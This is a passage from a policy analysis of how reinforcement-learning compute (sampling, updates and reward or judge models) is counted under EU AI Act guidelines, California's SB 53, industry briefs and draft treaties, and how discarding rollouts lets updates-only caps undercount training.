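That is well short of a fifth. Even at the H800's higher peak speed for 8-bit numbers, 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the result is 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure was probably lower than a fifth. The alternative, that V3's pre-training took far fewer operations than the cost model estimates, is unlikely because 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.8 million GPU-hours implies 29% utilisation, which is ordinary for pre-training.

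Denain and Wu's range of 5 to 20% for RL puts R1-Zero's RL between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 0.6 to 2.5% of the estimate for V3. The R1-Zero figure is an estimate based on hours that the developer disclosed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a fifth of V3's compute would be almost six times the post-training limit, while the R1-Zero figure would be within it. The base model would exceed the draft's separate limit for training runs either way.

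R1 took about 80 more hours on the same 512 GPUs, and producing the worked examples for its supervised fine-tuning took about 5,000 GPU-hours. If R1-Zero's run also counts towards R1, the total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of V3's. DeepSeek's list leaves out the preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and has no separate item for training the helpfulness reward model that the same paper mentions.

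### Post-training that outgrew pre-training

In May 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning, in which they included RL from human feedback, used little compute compared with pre-training, so counting it would hardly change a model's total. They noted one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose developers used about twice as much compute for fine-tuning as for pre-training.

Cursor reported something similar in February 2026. The company makes a code editor with built-in AI and trains its own coding models, called Composer, on top of other companies' base models. According to its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), it scaled RL up twentyfold over the previous version while keeping the same pre-trained model, and post-training then used more compute than pre-training the base model had. If RL made up nearly all of that post-training, the RL for the previous version, released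 only a few months earlier, had taken at least about a twentieth as much compute as pre-training.

Cursor built the next version, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that Cursor's own training used roughly three quarters of the total compute and Moonshot's base model used the rest (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, March 2026). Cursor's training included continued pre-training as well as RL, so RL's share was at most about three quarters.

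Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base model. Creeta's blog post *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* puts Cursor's own training at about 85% of the total, citing a graphic from the launch. This figure is second-hand, so it should carry less weight than Cursor's own statements. If both percentages are right and use the same measure, Cursor's added training grew from about three times the base model's compute to almost six times within two months.

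None of these statements gives an absolute number or defines "compute". If Cursor compared GPU-hours, RL's share of the operations would be lower, for the same reason as in Thomson Reuters' figures. If it compared operations, it must have estimated Moonshot's pre-training compute from outside. Cursor also had a strong reason to stress its own contribution, since Robinson was responding to users who had found traces of Kimi in Composer 2. But the February statement that post-training had overtaken pre-training predates that dispute.

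The next Composer model should be easier to account for, because one developer would control both the reinforcement learning and the rest of the training. Cursor announced in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute.

### Estimates of growth at the largest laboratories

According to the post by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting the AI Act. Their rough estimate is that training o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to reason probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. According to a footnote, nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain whether o1 was based on GPT-4o, or how much compute it took relative to that model.

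The same post estimates that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, a lab whose reasoning training takes 10% as much compute as its pre-training would use equal amounts for both within about five months. The post therefore projected that reasoning training "could soon constitute the majority of total training compute in frontier models".

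The growth rate cannot have lasted long after that. Tenfold every five months is about 250-fold a year, and tenfold every three months is 10,000-fold. A laboratory can increase RL compute this fast while RL is a small part of its compute budget. Once RL uses as many chips as pre-training, further growth requires buying more chips or taking them from other work. The estimate therefore describes the period when RL was catching up with pre-training, and is weak evidence of how compute was split between them in 2026.

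Experiments on small models suggest that RL's share of training compute should keep rising as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, from July 2026, compares combinations of model size, number of pre-training tokens and RL compute to find the one that earns the highest reward for a fixed total budget. Extra pre-training was the better use of compute at low budgets, but at higher budgets the best combination used a larger model and gave RL a proportionally larger share. The paper counts sampling as part of RL, so that share includes more than the updates.

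These experiments are far smaller than commercial training. One of the model families in the paper has 20 million parameters, whereas the Qwen model behind Thomson-1.0-Large has 17 billion active ones. The best split may also depend on the tasks and on how much usable pre-training text is left. The study gives a reason to think that RL's growth at the laboratories was more than a fashion, but it doesn't contain their actual figures.

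The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling compute for RL, and that RL was behind the major capability gains of the preceding months. Their assessment agrees with Cursor's reports and with the experiments on small models, but it doesn't include the amount of compute used for RL, which is needed to count it toward a cap.

### Failed runs and experiments

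These shares count only runs that ended in a finished model, and RL runs often fail. For the larger of the two Cantonese models, failed attempts used 775 GPU-hours, in addition to the 1,223 used by the successful second RL stage. Including the failed attempts raises the two models' combined RL total by 46%, from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours. The figures for the Indic model exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches, so its developers may have used considerably more than 763 GPU-hours on RL.

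The gap is probably much larger at companies that do their own research. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million of $5 billion), 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

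These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually achieve lower utilisation than final runs, so the remaining 77 to 90% of spending probably bought a smaller share of the operations. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated training compute went into a single video model, for which estimates range from $5 million to $51 million. Thomson Reuters reports a similar pattern, with less than $450,000 spent on the final training run of its large model and about $40 million on the whole development, although the latter includes salaries, fees and reusable infrastructure.

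A cap on a single model's training would not normally cover an experiment that produced a different model. The boundary is less clear for RL than for pre-training, because a developer can start several RL runs from the same base model, keep the best result and discard the others. Of the accounts above, only *CantoneseLLM v2* reports the compute used for failed runs.

### What the closed laboratories have not published

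Outsiders cannot reconstruct these figures for the closed frontier models of 2026 because the developers do not disclose the models' parameters. Denain and Wu wrote in March 2026 that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, and that a lack of reliable spending data was the main obstacle to extending their analysis beyond three companies. Their best source was the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai filed before listing in Hong Kong in January, which give total research spending but no separate figure for RL. They hoped that the listings they expected from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring more data.

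To calculate RL's share of a closed model's training compute, an outsider would need to know the numbers of active parameters, pre-training tokens and tokens sampled in RL, and how many of those sampled tokens the trainer used. The compute used for scoring is also unknown. Epoch AI's database leaves it out, along with other supporting work, because it counts only pre-training and post-training.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends disclosures that would close most of this gap. It suggests that papers on RL report total FLOP, the model's size, and how the FLOP are divided among rollouts, policy updates and feedback from reward models. The recommendation is based on experiments on how best to use a fixed number of FLOP. Model size matters because a larger policy model uses more compute per token, which leaves room for fewer rollouts and updates. Thomson Reuters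 comes closest to this form of disclosure, with a separate row for its judges, but its figures still combine rollouts and updates.

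## What do current rules and treaty drafts say about RL compute?

Thomson Reuters counted the compute used by its judge models but not the compute used to generate its synthetic data. Most rules and proposals treat RL as a single activity or do not mention it, so a developer like this one has to work out from general wording whether sampling or judging counts. The European Commission's guidelines are the most specific, as they cover discarded samples and the training of reward models.

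### The European Commission's two definitions

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model. Recital 111, part of the act's explanatory preamble, counts compute used for all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recital 111 does not mention RL, but Recital 97 lists it among the usual methods of training a general-purpose model, so the lawmakers evidently regarded it as training.

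The European Commission explained how to count training compute in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

For a model without systemic risk, the annex defines training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model. A provider checking whether its model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP must also use the cumulative count.

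The narrow definition matters mostly for small models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. One of the models behind that figure has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. If its developer added an RL run that sampled 1 trillion tokens and trained on each once, the updates would add 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, for a total of 9.8 × 10²², just below the threshold. Sampling would add another 0.8 × 10²² and bring the total to 1.06 × 10²³, just above it. The compute added by sampling is well within the 30% error that the Commission tolerates in an estimate, so it would seldom decide a real case.

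The annex does not settle whether sampling contributes "directly" to an update. Updates require rollouts, which is an argument for including them. But "directly" would exclude little if it also covered compute one step back, and the Commission deals with data generation separately, under the cumulative count. The narrow count therefore more likely covers only the updates.

Sampling belongs in the cumulative count, although the Commission never mentions rollouts. Its general rule is that providers should include all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a model learns from synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, its provider should count the forward passes that generated the data, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because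 it had to generate them all to find the best 10.

RL rollouts fit this description well, since developers seldom publish them. Even if "synthetic data" means only a dataset prepared before training starts, the general rule would still apply, because an RL run could not improve the model without sampling. In the earlier example of a run that trains on a tenth of its samples, the cumulative count is more than four times the narrow count, if the narrow count includes only the updates.

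The cumulative count also includes the compute that went into any existing model the developer starts from. This matters for RL, which nearly always starts from an already trained model. A cumulative total for Thomson Reuters' large model would therefore include the compute used to train the Qwen base model, which the company's own count leaves out.

### Exemptions for scorers, tests and failed runs

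The Commission lists six kinds of compute that a provider need not include in the cumulative count, and says the list may change as technology evolves. The most important for RL is compute used to train "auxiliary model(s) such as value functions or reward models". Learned verifiers are not on the list, but "such as" could include them, since they do the same job as reward models. If a developer trains a verifier with RL, as the AdvancedIF researchers did, the exemption would presumably also cover the verifier's own rollouts, because they are part of its training.

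The exemption holds "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the annex. In PPO, the critic, or value function, can be the policy model itself with one extra output. Training the critic then also changes the policy model's parameters. Compute that contributes directly to those parameter updates must always be included, yet compute for training a value function need not be. The conflict makes little difference in practice, because software that uses one model as both policy and critic normally handles both objectives in the same forward and backward pass.

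The Commission exempts the training of auxiliary models but does not mention running them. It also does not mention judge models, which developers run but do not train. The general rule suggests that running any of these models counts, because their scores determine what the policy model learns. The Commission also exempts "purely diagnostic processes", which include model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but only if they do not enhance the model's capabilities. A judge model's compute is therefore exempt when it grades a finished model's answers for a test report, but grading rollouts for use in training is hard to call purely diagnostic.

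Read literally, the rules oddly let a developer leave out the compute for training a reward model but require it to include the compute for running it. Thomson Reuters, at least, seems to have read the general rule this way, since it included its judges' GPUs when it applied the Commission's hardware method.

The same reasoning applies to the smaller passes in an RL run. The Commission exempts recomputing activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass, when this is done to save memory. The extra forward pass in Apple's RLAX serves a different purpose, so it doesn't fit that exemption. Running a frozen reference model doesn't fit any exemption either, and a careful provider would count both passes.

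Failed RL runs fall under a different exemption, which lets providers leave out compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed experiments in generating synthetic data. The failed RL attempts behind the larger Cantonese model would probably qualify, provided that none of them supplied parameters or data for the final run. A developer can therefore leave out a run it abandoned, though it still counts the bad rollouts within a successful run.

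Two further exemptions concern training data generated by models. A provider need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Taken literally, this would let a developer publish its rollouts and exclude the compute used to sample them. In distillation, where a model learns from the outputs of a parent model, the provider need not count the parent's training compute, even if the parent acquired its skills through a large RL run. The compute used to generate the parent's outputs still counts unless those outputs are public.

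### What changed from the April 2025 draft

The Commission had consulted on an earlier version in April 2025. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* did list "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", alongside pre-training and fine-tuning, as an activity that developers carry out as part of training.

That kind of RL relies on a reward model, so a provider following the draft could reasonably have concluded that training the reward model counted too. The final guidelines drop the example and add an exemption for auxiliary models, so the Commission moved towards counting less of the compute used for reward models.

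The final text is stricter than the draft on discarded samples, or at least clearer. In the draft, the AI Office recognised that developers often generate several outputs and keep only one, and that a provider who buys synthetic data may not know how many the seller rejected. It therefore accepted reasonable estimates, as long as the provider documented the method. The draft assumed that rejected outputs mattered but did not state that they counted. The final text states that they do and adds the example of 100 samples.

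The final guidelines also changed the test for which activities count. In the draft, an activity counted if it was part of training or fed directly into it, but work done before the large pre-training run, such as research, prototyping, small test runs and tuning settings, did not. Because RL takes place after pre-training, this did not settle whether failed RL runs counted. The final guidelines drop the cutoff and base the test on how the compute contributed to the model. They exempt experiments that only taught the developers something, regardless of when they took place.

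In the draft, an approximation was presumed valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. The final guidelines allow an overall error of 30% of the reported figure, which is enough to hide an entire step of an RL run when RL is a modest part of the total. The compute figure for recognising a general-purpose model also rose, from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP.

The AI Office had also assumed that pre-training made up the "vast majority" of cumulative compute. It therefore wanted providers to estimate their pre-training compute beforehand and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers below the threshold were to keep monitoring their compute after pre-training in case they crossed it. For models such as Cursor's, whose developers used more compute for post-training than for pre-training, this later monitoring would matter more than the initial estimate. A model could cross the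 threshold in the middle of an RL run, and the provider would notice only if it kept a running total of the compute used for sampling and updates.

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as experience and technology require, and it may amend or withdraw them. Thomson Reuters used the guidelines' hardware method in its August 2026 report, which suggests that the July 2025 text was still in use then, though some paragraphs may have changed.

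### State laws in the US

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law gives developers of the largest models duties intended to prevent catastrophes, but it does not cap training compute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting compute from "both initial training and subsequent fine-tuning or modifications" together.

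RL on a pre-trained model is a later modification on any ordinary reading, so it belongs in the total under California's SB 53, but it is unclear which RL steps count. Suppose a model used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ for RL, including both sampling and updates. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the law applies. If the trainer used every sample once, the updates were three quarters of the RL compute, or 3.75 × 10²⁵. A developer who counted only the updates from the RL stage would get a total of 9.75 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the law did not apply. As the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, SB 53 has no margin of error comparable to the Commission's 30%, so the developer would have to choose a reading and defend it.

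California may revise its definition of a frontier model. The law firm ZwillGen reports that SB 53 requires an annual review of the definition to keep it in line with federal and international usage. If the state adopted the EU's usage, the European Commission's rules on discarded samples and reward models could come to apply in California. ZwillGen also notes that the law recommends that future safety legislation consider more than computing power, since smaller systems may become dangerous too.

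New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum compared the bill version with SB 53 and found that the bill had a narrower liability standard, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. This difference does not affect how a developer counts RL compute.

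### The industry's own brief

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, published *Measuring Training Compute* in May 2024. The brief does not mention RL, sampling or reward models, but several of its recommendations would affect how RL compute is counted.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends treating a system built from several models as a single model only if the developer trained them together, at least partly, from end to end. It gives the example of a chat model and a safety filter that were trained independently. These are separate models, and the developer should report the compute of each individually, if it has to report it at all. A reward model that was trained in advance and then frozen resembles the safety filter, so its training compute would not be added to the policy model's total. For a critic trained during the same run, the answer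 depends on whether it shares parameters with the policy model. If it does, the two are trained end to end and form one model. If the critic is a separate network, no gradient passes between them, and the recommendation suggests counting it separately.

The Forum also recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. For failed RL runs, this gives the same result as the Commission's guidelines. For discarded rollouts, the same reasoning might give a different result, because an unused rollout leaves no information in the model either. But the brief is about versions and branches of a model, and applying it to samples would mean guessing what the Forum's members would have agreed to.

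The Forum's advice on estimating compute suits pre-training better than RL. Developers can calculate compute from the model's architecture or, for a first assessment, multiply chip-days by the chip's peak speed. Unlike the Commission's hardware method, this second method doesn't adjust for utilisation. The example run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, at the low utilisation assumed for it earlier, took about 1.5 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At peak speed, those hours would give 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost seven times the actual figure. An estimate this high would reliably clear a model if it still fell below a threshold, but it would be a poor basis for banning a run.

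Other recommendations reduce what a developer has to report. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its examples are small parts of the model's arithmetic, so omitting a whole step of the RL run would stretch the allowance. Thomson Reuters could not have omitted the judges for its large model, because they used 5.6% of the total, slightly over the limit. Developers would also report only the best model derived from a given foundation model in each six-month period. A laboratory that started ten RL runs from one base model in that period and kept all ten results would report only one of them.

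### A proposal to count everything upstream

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, wanted to close loopholes they saw in the industry brief and the Commission's draft. Although they do not discuss RL by name, their first principle is to count all the compute a developer spends "upstream of the final AI system", even if it was not strictly needed or was not part of the final training run.

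This would cover every step of an RL run, because sampling, training a reward model and running a judge are all upstream of the final model. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out recomputations and discarded branches, so failed runs would count too. For the two Cantonese models, including failed runs would raise the RL total by almost half.

Their main concern is distillation, because a developer can use little compute to train a model on the outputs of one that took far more, and report only the smaller figure. According to the paper, DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the outputs of R1, but its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the compute used to train R1. DeepSeek also built R1 on V3's base model. Casper and colleagues read the Commission's draft as also requiring teacher models to count. The guidelines that the Commission adopted exempt the training of parent models, which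 leaves open the loophole that the three researchers wanted to prevent.

Two of the paper's principles exclude some compute that would otherwise count toward the total. The second exempts compute that went into existing, openly available resources. A developer who used an open model as the judge would count the compute used to run it but not the compute used to train it. The training of an open base model would also be exempt, which is the opposite of the Commission's rule. To stop companies from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as somebody else's, the paper suggests still counting the compute behind anything the developer itself released in the six months or so before the project began.

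The third principle exempts work that only reduces risks to society and does not make the model more capable, such as fine-tuning it to refuse criminal requests. An RL stage done only for that purpose could be exempt, including its rollouts and reward model. Most RL runs would not qualify, because developers commonly mix rewards for refusing dangerous requests with rewards for being helpful. The developer would have to justify the exemption in a report that outsiders can audit.

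Casper and colleagues would also make developers itemise their compute, giving a description, calculation and total for each activity. They propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that a project that looks small by one measure can still be caught by the other. They want both because machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data from people is expensive and takes none. Separate thresholds also suit RL, because sampling costs money by keeping chips busy but doesn't perform many operations.

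All of this would produce a larger total than the other approaches, which a cap would have to take into account. The paper takes no position on where thresholds should be and was not written for any particular law.

### RL in the draft treaties

Treaty drafts give less detail on the parts of an RL run. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of the eight proposals they compared cover post-training compute. Scher and colleagues' proposal sets a separate limit for it, while Miotti's would require developers to obtain a licence or accept monitoring but sets no numerical limit. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also limit processing speed, with bans starting at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A speed limit on a whole cluster, whatever its workload, would remove the need to decide which RL steps count as training.

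The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. Article II lists RL among the examples, along with fine-tuning and iterative self-play, and defines a run's compute as the "number of mathematical operations done". Article IV bans runs above the limits. The gradient updates of an RL run clearly count. Whether sampling counts depends on how much of the activity belongs to the "process".

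The definition can be read to exclude sampling from the compute count. Sampling changes no parameters, and this seems to have mattered to the drafters, because they include large hyperparameter searches (trials of many training settings) only if these searches "update parameters". Article VII also has inspectors distinguish "permitted inference" from "prohibited training", and sampling is technically inference.

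The case for including sampling is stronger. Self-play consists largely of a model generating games or tasks against itself, so it would be strange to name it as an example of training and then leave out most of its computation. The definition also includes gradient-free search methods such as evolution strategies, whose operations are almost all forward passes. If forward passes without an update did not count, an evolution run of any size would count as using almost no compute under the agreement. In the notes to Article II, Scher and colleagues describe the limits as applying to the "total operations used to train an AI", which also suggests a broad count.

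Still, the notes on Articles II and IV do not settle the question, since neither set mentions rollouts. The Article II notes discuss how to define AI and measure chip capacity, and the Article IV notes explain why the limits are where they are and why inspectors need access to training data. For some other terms, such as AI chips, the drafters added a reminder that an annex would have to define them more precisely, but they added none for the definition of a training run.

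The agreement does provide a way to settle the question later. The Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the agreement, can propose changes to technical definitions, and any member of the Executive Council can veto them. The council's first members would be the United States and China. Deciding before signing would be better, because by the time of a later decision each government would know which reading suited its own companies.

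Under the agreement, training a reward model is a separate training run with its own compute count and limit, because it optimises that model's parameters. If the developer starts from an existing language model, as is common, the run is post-training. Nothing in Articles II and IV adds the reward model's operations to those of the policy model. Running a reward model or a judge model is inference, which counts only if one regards it as part of the RL process, by the same argument as for sampling.

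The draft bases approval on an estimate and on documents that do not fit RL very well. Before a run of 10²² FLOP or more, the developer must hand over all the training code and data and estimate the total FLOP. Pre-training data exists by then, but in RL the developer has the tasks and scorers, and the policy model writes the rollouts during the run. Rollouts can also get longer as training proceeds, as they did for the Cantonese models, so an honest estimate of the sampling compute can turn out too low. The developer could hand over rollouts as the run produced them, but the draft contains no procedure for this.

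The Technical Body can also restrict RL without relying on compute counts, through its list of approved AI techniques. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on the list. If the Technical Body left an RL algorithm off, developers could not use it at that scale, even in runs far below the compute limits.

### How the texts compare

In the table below, "implied" means general wording covers the step without naming it. "Not named" means the wording leaves unclear whether the step is covered. None of these texts mentions program checks or the computers that host the tasks.

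| Text | Sampling | Updates | Training the scorers | Running the scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, models without systemic risk | Probably not counted | Counted | Not counted | Probably not counted |
| European Commission, cumulative count | Counted (implied), including discarded samples | Counted | Exempt | Counted (implied) |
| AI Office, April 2025 draft | Counted (implied) | Counted | Not named, arguably counted | Not named, arguably counted |
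| SB 53, as described by the Future of Privacy Forum | Not named | Counted | Not named | Not named |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not named | Counted | Separate total, if the scorer is a separate model | Not named |
| Casper and colleagues | Counted (implied) | Counted | Counted (implied), except for open models | Counted (implied) |
| Scher and colleagues | Not named, wording favours counting | Counted | Counted as a run of its own | Not named |

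## What does a cap miss if it counts only gradient updates?

The European Commission's count for models without systemic risk probably covers only the gradient updates of an RL run. A cap could use the same rule, which would be easy to apply, but a developer could then stay under the cap by generating far more answers and training on only a few. Experiments on small models suggest that this works up to a point.

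### The case for counting only updates

An updates-only rule is simple because an update takes about 6P operations per token, where P is the number of parameters, and the trainer's logs record the number of tokens. The same formula applies to pre-training, so one rule covers all of a model's training. A rule that includes sampling also needs a count of the generated tokens, which is harder to get when the software discards rollouts or processes the same text repeatedly.

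A cap that counts only gradient updates also measures the step that changes the model. If a company generates a trillion tokens with a model and never trains on them, the model's capabilities don't change.

Sampling is also inference, the same computation a chatbot performs when it answers a customer. A cap that includes sampling therefore has to separate the forward passes used for training from those used to serve customers. A cap on updates avoids this problem because it doesn't count ordinary use.

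If the trainer uses every sample once, leaving sampling out of the cap does little harm. Updates are then three quarters of the operations, so the drafters could cap updates at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP instead of capping updates and sampling together at 10²³. This works only if the proportion stays fixed, and the developer can change it by choosing how many samples to train on.

### How discarding samples lowers the count

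In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens. If it trains on only a tenth of the samples, the gradient updates take 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is under a cap of 10²³, but the full run takes 2.6 × 10²³.

This developer could generate even more, since its updates are still below the limit. The table shows how many tokens the model could generate under each rule before reaching a cap of 10²³ FLOP.

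| Share of samples used for updates | Tokens allowed, updates-only cap | Actual operations in that run (FLOP) | Tokens allowed, cap on sampling and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| A quarter | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| A tenth | 1.7 × 10¹² | 4.3 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ |
| A sixteenth | 2.7 × 10¹² | 6.3 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |

If the cap also covers sampling, discarding samples can raise the number of generated tokens at most fourfold, because sampling alone would reach the cap at 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. An updates-only cap does not limit the number of generated tokens.

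The same difference affects rules that depend on the size of post-training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the United States count fine-tuning toward its threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. If the base model in the example had taken 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the RL run would be 26% of that by the full count but 6% by the updates alone, so counting only updates would leave the run out of the total.

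Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss a developer who uses less compute for training and more for inference when people use the finished model. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than is compute-optimal usually makes up for about 100 times less training. They recommend that compute thresholds account for this, although the developer has to run the extra inference every time someone uses the model. RL sampling is done once, and what the model learns from it stays in the parameters, so there is a better case for counting it than for counting ordinary use.

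All of this matters for a cap only if extra samples can make up for missing updates.

### Training on selected samples

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test. Its method, PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling), generates many rollouts for each question, scores them all, and trains on the subset whose scores vary the most. When scores are either 0 or 1, that subset usually has equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 10 of 64 rollouts are right and the trainer keeps 16, it uses 8 right and 8 wrong.

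Keeping only the best rollouts worked less well, because the model got no feedback on its mistakes. Keeping a random subset gives the same update on average as generating fewer rollouts. The benefit of the extra sampling therefore comes from choosing rollouts by score and keeping some bad ones.

Xu and colleagues tested PODS on maths and chemistry questions in six set-ups, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. PODS always trained on a quarter of its rollouts. In two set-ups, PODS and ordinary GRPO both trained on 16 rollouts per question, but PODS chose its 16 from 64. An updates-only cap would count the same compute per step for both methods, although a PODS step took about 75% more operations by the 2P and 6P formulas. Models trained with PODS were more accurate throughout training. PODS steps also took longer because of the extra sampling, so at any given time PODS had probably done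 fewer updates than GRPO. An updates-only cap would miss this substitution of sampling for updates.

In two other set-ups, both methods generated 512 rollouts per question. GRPO trained on all of them and PODS on 128, which lowers the compute for updates by 75% and the full total by 56%. Across the six set-ups, PODS reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. Developers therefore have a reason to discard rollouts even without a cap, and doing so isn't necessarily an attempt to evade one.

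In the set-up where Xu and colleagues varied the numbers, about 64 rollouts per question worked best. Results got worse beyond 128, partly because the GPU ran short of memory and generation slowed down, which would matter less to a developer with more chips. Training on only 4 of 64 rollouts was still viable, and updates are then 16% of the run's operations, though Xu and colleagues recommend training on a quarter to a half of the rollouts.

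Other researchers have reported gains from similar methods:

- *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) applies the PODS selection rule to models that call tools. For the same or less training time, the model performed better. Updates took most of the time even with four rollouts per question, partly because the answers were short.
- *GRPODropout* (2026) reports that removing some of the rollouts before the update can improve the model's performance.
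- *Learn from the Gap* (2026) describes a trainer that drops redundant rollouts before it runs the extra forward passes for the old and reference models. Each discarded token then saves 10P operations instead of 6P. The number of update steps was the same for all the methods compared, so the gains did not come from taking fewer steps.
- *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) selects questions instead of answers. The model first generates a few pilot rollouts, and the trainer concentrates on the questions where the scores vary. With the same number of updates, this reached a higher peak accuracy than GRPO and DAPO, another RL algorithm. The experiments included a model with 14 billion parameters.

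### More rollouts or more update steps

A developer can also generate more rollouts per question and take fewer update steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how best to divide a fixed amount of sampling. They define total compute as

total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × number of steps.

For example, a run that uses 32 problems per step generates about a million rollouts with either 8 rollouts per problem for 4,096 steps or 512 rollouts per problem for 64 steps.

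The experiments used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. Most trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO, and some of these were repeated with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Problems were classed as easy if Qwen2.5-7B solved them in 30 to 60% of attempts before training, and hard if it solved them in at most 6.25%, or one in 16.

With little compute, a few rollouts per problem and many update steps gave the best results. As the compute budget grew, small groups of rollouts stopped improving and larger groups overtook them. On the easy problems, the best group size rose to 512 rollouts, and 2,048 did no better. On the hard problems, the best size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 ended with lower scores than smaller groups. Changing the number of problems per step moved the score on the easy problems by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of rollouts per problem.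 On the hard problems the two effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%.

More rollouts help with hard problems because they find rare correct answers. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains a correct answer 15% of the time, a group of 64 does 47% of the time, and a group of 512 does 99% of the time. On easy problems, Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups mostly made the model more likely to get all of several attempts right. But if the model almost never solves a problem, it learns nothing from hundreds of rollouts, and the compute is better used for more updates on problems it can sometimes solve.

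The best group size also depended on the number of training problems. With 6,000 problems, scores kept improving up to 512 rollouts. With 500 problems, the best size was 256, and at 512 the model overfit, getting better on the training problems but worse on new ones.

These results alone do not show that a developer could get around a cap that counts only updates. Cheng and colleagues trained on every rollout, including those in groups where every score was the same, so updates took about three times as many operations as sampling regardless of group size. In the example above, the runs with 64 and 4,096 steps would use the same update compute if their answers were equally long. Using larger groups would make a cap on the number of update steps easy to avoid, but not a cap on update FLOP, unless the developer also discarded some rollouts.

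Larger groups of rollouts can reduce the share that a trainer discards. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 RL steps with 16 rollouts per question. With 512 rollouts per question, its maths performance started rising again. The trainer drops groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the trainer would drop 85% of groups of 16 but fewer than 1% of groups of 512. The share of rollouts used for updates therefore rises, and a count of updates alone would include most of the additional compute.

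### Evidence that extra sampling adds little

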